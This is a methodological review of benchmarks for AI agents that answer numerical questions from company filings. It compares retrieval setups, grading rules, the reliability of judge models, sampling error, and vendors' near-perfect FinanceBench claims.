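The 50 human experts had search tools but had not helped write the questions. Their 73.3% seems low for "simple" lookups, which analysts typically complete in five to ten minutes. Hu and colleagues don't break down the human errors. But a person could easily pick the wrong source or a revised figure, since the questions include little-known items such as Lands' End's additional paid-in capital, and some answers must match exactly after rounding. With 119 questions, the five-point gap between Grok 4 and the experts is within the margin of error.

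Gemini's 22.7% without search must come from memory or lucky guesses. Hu and colleagues object that models may have memorized answers to Finance Agent's questions, since they are all about the past. The benchmark's first version used documents from 2024 onwards to reduce this risk, but the models of late 2026 were probably trained on many of those filings.

Most products took their figures from news articles instead of filings, so they failed on details that journalists rarely report, such as prepaid expenses. A tool that searches EDGAR directly should help. A general web search may find a company's revenue quickly, but less prominent balance sheet items are more likely to appear only in the filing.

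### Asking a database instead

An agent can skip the filings if their figures are already in a database. Kim and Huang tested this with 500 questions, each about a single number. They work for Daloopa, which sells such a database and supplied the one used in the test, along with the questions and gold answers.

Their agents could make three kinds of database call. The first turns a company's name or ticker into an identifier, the second lists the measures available for that company, and the third returns the values for the chosen measures and periods. With reasoning switched on, the results were:

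| Agent | Web search only | Web search and database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |

Kim and Huang emphasize Claude's 71-point gain with the database, but the other two agents gained only 18 and 21 points. They give two reasons for the difference. Claude's web search returned short extracts instead of whole pages, so it couldn't read the tables in a filing. It also didn't commit to an answer on 55% of the questions, sometimes after an extract had included the right number. A version of Claude that could open web pages would very likely have scored much higher in the test without the database.

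Even the smaller gains overstate the database's advantage, because the agents that used it were searching the source of the answer key. Every answer was in the database, under the same definition as in the key, whereas an analyst may need a figure that the vendor omits or defines differently. None of the web agents had a tool for searching EDGAR, so the experiment doesn't compare the database with an agent built to read filings. Although the result comes from a company that sells a database, it is still useful because it shows that an agent with a good database can find a single figure about 90% of the time.

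With the database, the agent no longer has to find the filing and the page or read the table. The database also stores the unit with each value, which should prevent most scale errors. The agent still has to choose the right measure and period, and most of the remaining mistakes occur there. Of Claude's 46 errors with the database, 29 involved the period and 9 the wrong measure, such as gross instead of net production. Only one was a sign error.

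Many of the period errors come from the database's conventions. Daloopa names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it starts, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY". FinanceBench and most agents name it after the year in which it ends, so these agents asked for "2023FY" and got figures for the following year. Daloopa also stores some annual totals only under the fourth quarter. To get Marriott Vacations' timeshare sales for the whole of 2020, which were $656 million, an agent had to ask for "2020Q4". Daloopa files forecasts under the period in which the company announced them instead of the period they refer to.

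Kim and Huang say that better documentation of these conventions could prevent most of the errors, which seems plausible, although they didn't test it. Claude answered 95.8% of questions correctly for non-US companies whose fiscal year ends in December, but only 11 of 17 (64.7%) for those whose fiscal year ends in March.

Only a third of the questions concern annual figures, and almost half are about companies listed outside the US, so the 90.8% is not a score on 10-Ks. Claude's accuracy was about 93% on the 271 questions about items in the three main financial statements. That is close to the 91.4% that the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached in LEDGER when it read the values from whole annual reports. The questions are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that models read figures from a document about as reliably as they query a database, and that the main benefit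 of a database is that the agent doesn't have to find the right document.

*FinNextAssist* (2026) provides some further support for structured data. Its agent system gained more on Finance Agent questions than on FinDeepResearch, a benchmark of long company reports, where it gained 10.5 points. The paper suggests that access to structured data and calculation by a program matter more for questions about exact figures in filings. The developers are again reporting on their own system. The two features also changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

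### What else an agent's score measures

Each score on a model leaderboard reflects the model together with its tools, instructions and time limit. Changing any of these can affect the score as much as changing the model.

FinSearchComp tested DeepSeek-R1 both on DeepSeek's own website and on YuanBao, a Tencent product that added a source of financial data. Across the global and Chinese sets, accuracy on current prices rose from 37.3% on DeepSeek's website to 69.2% on YuanBao, but accuracy on simple historical lookups rose only from 35.2% to 40.3%. The added data may not explain all of the improvement, because the two products may also differ in their search engines and prompts.

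The search engine's effect on an agent's score is hard to separate from that of the rest of the system. Vals AI changed the search engine in Finance Agent between versions 1 and 1.1, and in October 2026 it published a separate Web Search Index, which its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* (2026) lists as new work. All models in Finance Agent use the same engine, so it shouldn't favour one of them much. In FinRetrieval, each agent used its own developer's web search, so the gap between Claude's 19.8% and GPT-5.2's 70.8% reflects these tools and how the agents used them more than how well the models understand finance.

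The harness can also make a model's score understate its ability. On version 1.1 of Finance Agent, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.00% without reasoning and 2.35% with it, below many smaller models. A score of zero on hundreds of questions, many of them easy, probably means the model couldn't operate the tools or submit its answers properly. Bigeard and colleagues describe their harness as relatively simple and warn that it doesn't represent commercial products, which often have better search and their own data.

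A short time limit would hurt a model that searches and checks carefully more than one that answers quickly. FinRetrieval allowed 120 seconds per question, while Finance Agent has allowed two hours since version 2. Of the 38 leading models on version 2.1, only Muse Ember averages less than two minutes per question, though Finance Agent's questions are much longer than FinRetrieval's. The recorded time also depends on the speed of the developer's servers. On version 1.1, the fairly small model Gemma 4 31B averaged an hour and a half per question.

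The best way to compare models is to give them all the same tools and assess each stage of the work separately. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 123 tasks and 15 model configurations. Every configuration could search the web, open pages and run Python. Models earned points for finding the facts, using proper sources, and calculating and reporting the answer. Claude Opus 5 earned the most points (87.59%), while GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks without any error (71.54%). On version 2 of Finance Agent, GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked only 32nd, with 53.76%. Model rankings evidently depend a good deal on the questions, the tools and the scoring.

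All 15 configurations did worse on calculating and reporting than on finding the facts. Wang and colleagues call this a common bottleneck, whereas FinDeepIndicator reports that nearly 88% of failures begin with the data. The scoring explains at least part of this apparent contradiction. One task asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the US and Canada in 2025 as a percentage of all US spending on social media advertising. It awards 50 points for finding the figures and 30 for the calculation and the answer. An agent that finds Meta's four quarterly figures but the wrong total for the industry loses 20 of the 50 points, or 40%. Its percentage will then be wrong too, so it also loses 20 of the 30 points, or 67%, even if it divides correctly.

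## Deciding whether an answer is correct

The last step is to compare the system's answer with the gold answer. Graders differ on how much rounding to accept and how to treat an answer that uses another unit or mentions several figures, so benchmarks can score the same answer differently.

### Three ways to compare numbers

For FinanceBench, a member of the research team read each of the 2,400 answers, and the team discussed the difficult ones. Islam and colleagues accepted very small rounding errors and answers in a different unit, such as billions instead of millions. They marked an answer wrong if its reasoning contradicted the gold evidence, even if the number was right. Human reviewers handle unexpected answers well, but "very small" is undefined, so two reviewers could disagree about an answer that is 1% off.

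Moslonka and colleagues let a program decide. If *a* is the model's value and *b* is the label, in the same unit, a LEDGER answer is correct when

|*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.0005 · |*b*|

Kobeissi and Langlais used a much looser rule for their 50 template questions. Their program removes commas and currency symbols, then collects every number in the model's answer and every number in the gold answer. The model gets credit if any number from one set is close to any number from the other:

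|*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.03 + 0.03 · |*b*|

Here *b* is either the model's number or the key's, depending on the order in which the code passes them. The order changes the accepted range only slightly. For the Amcor receivables, where the gold answer is 1,616, the program accepts answers from 1,567.5 to 1,664.5 if *b* is the key's number and from 1,568.9 to 1,666.0 if it is the model's.

The three rules treat possible answers to the Amcor question as follows:

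| Answer | Human review | Within 0.05% | Any number within about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,615.9 million | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| $1,600 million | Unclear | Wrong | Correct |
| $1,864.3 million | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| $1.616 billion | Correct | Correct if the model gives the scale as billions | Wrong, because 1.616 is far from 1,616 |
| $1,864.3 million, up from $1,615.9 million | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

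The last answer swaps the two years and still gets credit because one of its numbers matches. Years can also cause false matches. If a gold answer were "$1,616 million in 2020", the wrong answer "$1,864.3 million in 2020" would pass because both contain 2020. This can't happen with the Amcor question, whose gold answer is only a figure. But any answer that mentions 2020 would match a gold answer between roughly 1,960 and 2,080, even if the rest of the answer were wrong.

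The fixed 0.03 in the formula also makes the rule too lenient when the answer is a small ratio. With a gold answer of 0.019, the program accepts anything from about −0.01 to 0.05, including zero. The rule is too strict in other cases because the program rejects equivalent answers such as "1.9%". The net effect on a score is therefore hard to predict.

A 3% tolerance also accepts some of the most common mistakes. Using the wrong denominator for Centene's 2025 medical loss ratio gives 90.33% instead of 91.92%, which is close enough to pass. Last year's sales figure would also pass for any company whose sales grew by 2%. For numbers a system only has to copy, a tolerance as tight as LEDGER's seems right, provided the question specifies how to round.

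Calculated figures are harder to grade. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) re-ran the public questions of Finance Agent v2 with the agent that Vals AI supplies, and did their own grading with a tolerance of 0.5%. In one question about Caesars Entertainment, three runs started from three different versions of the same figure. Each was 0.6% to 2.1% off, so all three failed every check. None of the figures the agent retrieved reproduces the expected answer. A 3% tolerance would have accepted all three versions without showing which was right.

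### Rubrics and judge models

A program can check a single figure by comparing it with the gold answer, but some answers, such as those to Finance Agent questions, may be several paragraphs long. Most recent benchmarks therefore use a judge model, a language model that receives the question, the gold answer and the system's answer and decides whether the two answers agree.

A judge follows instructions instead of a formula, and these instructions also vary. Kim and Huang told their judge that "$1.5 billion" matches "1,500 million", and that either parentheses or a word such as "loss" can indicate a negative number. According to *Mint-Agent* (2026), a paper about models trained for finance, FinSearchComp's judge accepts an answer without a unit if the question already specifies one. Ma and colleagues told their judge to give no credit for units that are required but ambiguous, and to require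 an exact match if the question doesn't mention rounding. A judge that applied the rounding instruction literally could reject 1,615.9 for Amcor.

A rubric divides a long answer into separate checks. For the first version of Finance Agent, Bigeard and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the key points from each expert's answer, then reviewed them by hand. The judge looked for each point separately. It also checked whether anything in the answer contradicted the expert's, on the theory that models detect a contradiction more reliably than they confirm full agreement. The contradiction check can only catch errors on subjects the expert's answer covers, so it missed the wrong explanation in the published Netflix answer.

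In version 2, Vals AI gave each check a weight and marked some as "dealbreakers", the facts or numbers that an acceptable answer must have. If an answer fails any dealbreaker, its score is 0. Otherwise the score is

Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is the score on check *i* and *wᵢ* its weight. This is the partial-credit score, the main one on the leaderboard. The all-pass score counts only answers that pass every check.

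Suppose the Centene question had two dealbreakers, one per ratio, each with a weight of 3, and two minor checks, each with a weight of 1. (These weights are invented.) An answer with both ratios and one of the minor points would score 7/8, or 87.5%, under partial credit and zero under all-pass. An answer with one wrong ratio would score zero under both methods.

Vals AI gives two figures for the best all-pass score, 55.79% and 50.88%. The first is most likely current because it appears beside the final leader's partial-credit score of 65.40%, while the second is given without a model's name and is probably left over from an earlier leaderboard. If the two current scores belong to the same model, incomplete answers contribute only 9.6 points to its partial-credit score. If those answers earned 70% credit on average, they would make up about 14% of all answers, and another 30% would have scored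 zero. The model would therefore usually be either completely right or wrong on something essential.

In Galeone and colleagues' results, the scoring rule matters a lot for a weaker agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three runs of nine questions, it passed 171 of 270 checks, or 63%. But only 9 of its 27 answers passed every check marked as essential, so the other 18 would have scored zero under Vals AI's rule.

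### How reliable judges are with numbers

Judges make very few mistakes when the answers are whole numbers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of a simple program on 70,431 answers. They agreed on 99.31%. GPT-5 accepted 0.50% that the program rejected, and rejected 0.19% that the program accepted. The comparison leaves out about a quarter of the responses, the messiest ones, because the program couldn't extract an answer from them.

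The error rate was higher in *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long data-analysis tasks. People graded 450 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had accepted 22 answers that the graders considered wrong and rejected 9 that they considered right, which made the overall score about 3 points too high. Bigeard and colleagues had instead expected judges to reject correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones.

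Models that grade answers seem to be particularly weak on units. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 verdicts on school mathematics problems from each of three models. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15% but never rejected a correct answer. GPT-4o had a false negative rate of 10% but never accepted a wrong answer. All the errors involved units. These models are now old and their successors are probably better, but unit errors could still matter for 10-K benchmarks because almost every figure in a 10-K has a unit and a scale.

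The best check on the judging of financial figures comes from Kim and Huang, who reviewed all 524 answers that their judge, GPT-5.2, had marked wrong for agents with access to the database. They found that 13 of them (2.5%) were right. The judge's mistakes mostly involved signs, rounding, and answers that gave the value in several formats. Kim and Huang didn't review the 3,476 answers that the judge had marked right. If it had wrongly accepted 1% of those, that would add about 35 errors to the 13 they found.

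A judge may also accept a wrong number after calculating the correct one. In an example from *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a model checks a citation that gives a difference as 300. It correctly calculates 1,593 − 1,315 = 278, then accepts 300 as "a reasonable approximation", although it is 8% too high. This is one example from outside finance, but it is a good reason to state the tolerance as a number in the instructions. Having the model extract the value and unit and a program compare them is probably safer still.

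Intermediate figures need their own checks, because a judge that gives one verdict on a whole calculation could easily miss a wrong input. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into mathematical solutions and asked three judges to assess the reasoning. Changing a number in the middle of a solution didn't measurably reduce how often the judges accepted it. Changing the final answer did, though the weakest judge still accepted 71% of those solutions.

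Studies of AI judges in finance mostly report overall agreement with people. For FinFIRST, Wang and colleagues found a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.816 on 50 answers. Jiang and colleagues report 89 to 90% agreement for a combination of judges on Fin-RATE, after weighting the judges to fit the human scores. In *FinLFQA* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.807 for numerical correctness, but only 0.630 for whether the filing supported the claims. Support also takes a person longer to check than a number does, because it requires going back to the filing.

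It is easier for a judge model to be consistent than accurate. Galeone and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash vote three times on every check, and the votes differed on only 4 of 1,080 checks, but a judge that misread the same unit every time would be just as consistent.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Plain accuracy gives a refusal and a wrong answer the same score. A benchmark can separate them by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −*c* for a wrong answer, where *c* depends on how much harm a wrong figure would do.

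If each wrong answer subtracts *c* points from the number of correct answers, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 tie at 29 with FinanceBench's shared index when *c* is 0, but score 9 and −75 when *c* is 1. The penalty can also change which setup scores best. GPT-4-Turbo had 118 correct answers and 26 wrong ones with the whole filing, and 75 and 17 with an index of the relevant filing. The whole filing gives the higher score unless *c* is above (118 − 75) / (26 − 17), or about 4.8. A firm that sends figures straight into a valuation might well set *c* higher than that, but an analyst who checks every number would set it much lower.

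Small models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in how many of their wrong answers pass the automatic check. In Nandula's test, gpt-oss-20b and Granite-4.2-8B found 74.4% and 73.3% of the figures, but gpt-oss-20b gave 112 wrong answers that passed the check, compared with Granite's 64.

The rate of correct refusals is misleading by itself, because a program that always replied "not found" would score 100%. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 correctly replied "not found" to all 125 questions whose answer wasn't on the pages, but it found only 42.3% of the figures that were there.

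A system can also withhold answers that fail a check. Tesseract Academy tested this on FinanceBench's human-graded answers, using a check that needs no language model. Accuracy rose from 68.8% for all answers to 78.0% for those that passed, but only 60.5% passed.

### The right number from the wrong place

Tesseract Academy's check caught 57.4% of the wrong answers. It caught only 3.6% when it used the whole filing, presumably because a 10-K contains so many numbers that a wrong answer usually matches one of them.

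Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, trace where each number in an agent's answer came from. The benchmark has 540 questions about a fixed collection of 2,163 SEC documents. Only 120 of these questions are about financial statements in 10-Ks and 10-Qs. The others concern executives' deferred pay and Form 13F, in which investment managers report their shareholdings. Each number gets three separate verdicts:

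- Value: do the digits match the cited source, and is any arithmetic correct?
- Binding: does the number belong to the company, item, period, unit and scope that the answer gives?
- Support: is the source authoritative, and does it back up both the number and its meaning?

If a system gave 1,864.3 as Amcor's receivables for June 2020 and cited the balance sheet, the answer would pass on value but fail on binding, because that figure is for 2019. Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account". In one of their examples, Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's total current debt as 4,892, which was only the long-term debt due within a year. The correct total was 4,955. The two figures differ by 1.3%, so a grader allowing a 3% tolerance would have accepted the wrong one.

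These are the results for the questions about financial statements, as percentages of the numbers that the program could score:

| Agent | Value | Binding | Support | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 96.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.6% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 5.4% |

Zhu and colleagues emphasize that "wrong account" errors make up 67.5 to 81.8% of each agent's failures. Most of these errors come from Form 13F, where the error rate was 17 to 34%, and they are much rarer for financial statements. The figures cover only the numbers that the agents stated. Claude and GPT declined to give about 17% of the requested items, while DeepSeek declined only 3.3%.

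DeepSeek's results for statements show why a benchmark should judge separately whether the cited source supports a number. DeepSeek gave the right meaning for 92.5% of its numbers but a fully supporting source for only 81.5%. At least 11% of its numbers therefore had the right meaning but no valid source. An ordinary benchmark would probably accept most of these, but an analyst who followed the citations would not find the evidence.

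A number from the wrong account sometimes equals the gold answer. This happened with 37 of the 4,369 numbers scored, or less than 1%, so accidental credit is probably a minor problem for benchmarks that check only the final figure.

The grading program also makes mistakes. An early version failed to recognize some ways of writing a time period and counted some refusals as missing answers. Fixing 18 kinds of fault in the program raised Claude's binding score from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample of the verdicts and found that the program was wrong on about a fifth of the remaining binding failures and about 5% of the passes.

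### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even with perfect grading, a score is uncertain because the number of questions is limited. If a system gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). For GPT-4-Turbo's 79% on 150 FinanceBench questions, this is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 150) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. The formula assumes independent questions, but many in this sample share a filing or a company, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Bigeard and colleagues report standard errors of about 2.2 points for the best models on a set of 537 questions.

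When two systems answer the same questions, we can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions where one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose that, out of 150 questions, only the first system is right on six and only the second is right on three, so the first leads by three. Two equally good systems that differed on nine questions would split them at least this unevenly, in either direction, about half the time.

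An agent's score also changes from one run to the next. Galeone and colleagues ran the same agent with the same judge seven times on 18 questions. It passed between 105 and 123 of the 149 checks, a range of 12 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A single run on Finance Agent's public questions is therefore almost useless for measuring a small improvement.

Variation between runs affects the published leaderboard much less. If the variation is independent from question to question, going from 18 questions to 450 cuts it to a fifth, or a little under one point. Averaging three runs, as Vals AI does, would reduce it to about half a point. The choice of questions then matters far more than the variation between runs.

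Repeated tuning can make this noise look like progress. Galeone and colleagues let a program revise the agent's instructions and keep the changes that raised its score on the 18 questions. The score rose by 14 points on those questions, but by 1.5 points on nine questions the program hadn't used, with a confidence interval from −5.3 to +7.2.

### Near-perfect scores on FinanceBench

Several companies now report almost perfect results on FinanceBench. In *An AI Just Outperformed Wall Street Analysts on SEC Filings*, Fintool reports a score of 98% for its own product and 31% for GPT-4o with internet search. Vectify AI reports 98.7% for its system, Mafin 2.5.

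The most useful comparisons are with research papers. Wizwand's *Long-document Question Answering on FinanceBench (FB)*, a page that collects published scores, lists 89.33% for a system called SLIDERS and 82% for GPT 4.1 without it, both from April 2026. Alongside the results that Suresh and Pulivarthi and their colleagues published the same year, the scores are:

| System | Correct out of 150 | Score | 95% interval |
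|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo with the whole filing (2023) | 118 | 79% | 71–84% |
| RIT-RAG with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 126 | 84% | 77–89% |
| SLIDERS with GPT 4.1 | 134 | 89% | 83–93% |
| AgenticRAG with GPT-5-mini | 138 | 92% | 87–95% |
| GPT-5-mini with the evidence pages | 141 | 94% | 89–97% |
| Fintool | 147 | 98% | 94–99% |
| Mafin 2.5 | 148 | 98.7% | 95–100% |

(The counts are worked out from the scores, except for GPT-4-Turbo's. Fintool's assumes that the company used all 150 questions.)

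Fintool doesn't state who graded the answers, which questions it used or what counted as correct. It claims to outperform human analysts, but FinanceBench has no separate human score to support this. Vectify AI, by contrast, says it tested all 150 questions in the public sample and points out that some competitors tested only 100. A company could raise its score considerably by choosing which 50 to leave out.

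Both results are above the 94% that GPT-5-mini scored when given the evidence pages, which is possible because a better model could make fewer mistakes with the same pages. But if 2 to 7% of the gold answers are wrong, literal grading would mark a perfect analyst wrong on 3 to 10 of the 150 questions, for a score of 93 to 98%. A higher score suggests that the grader accepted valid answers that differed from the key, that the system reproduced some of the key's mistakes, or that FinanceBench's key has fewer mistakes than those of other benchmarks. Vectify AI itself warns that the gold answers may contain errors and ambiguities.

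Accepting valid alternatives is reasonable, but it makes the score depend on the grader's judgment, which is a problem when the grader works for the company that built the system. *Mint-Agent* is also vague about how answers were graded. It reports using FinanceBench's "official answer-matching procedure", but in the procedure Islam and colleagues describe, people read the answers.

A company can also improve its product by studying its mistakes on the public questions. Vectify AI's score rose from 38.0% for its first version to 98.7%. The increase surely includes real improvements, but Galeone and colleagues' experiment shows that little of a gain on familiar questions may carry over to new ones. The research papers use the same 150 questions and have some of the same weaknesses, but AgenticRAG's 92% is easier to interpret because its paper also tested the same model with the evidence pages.
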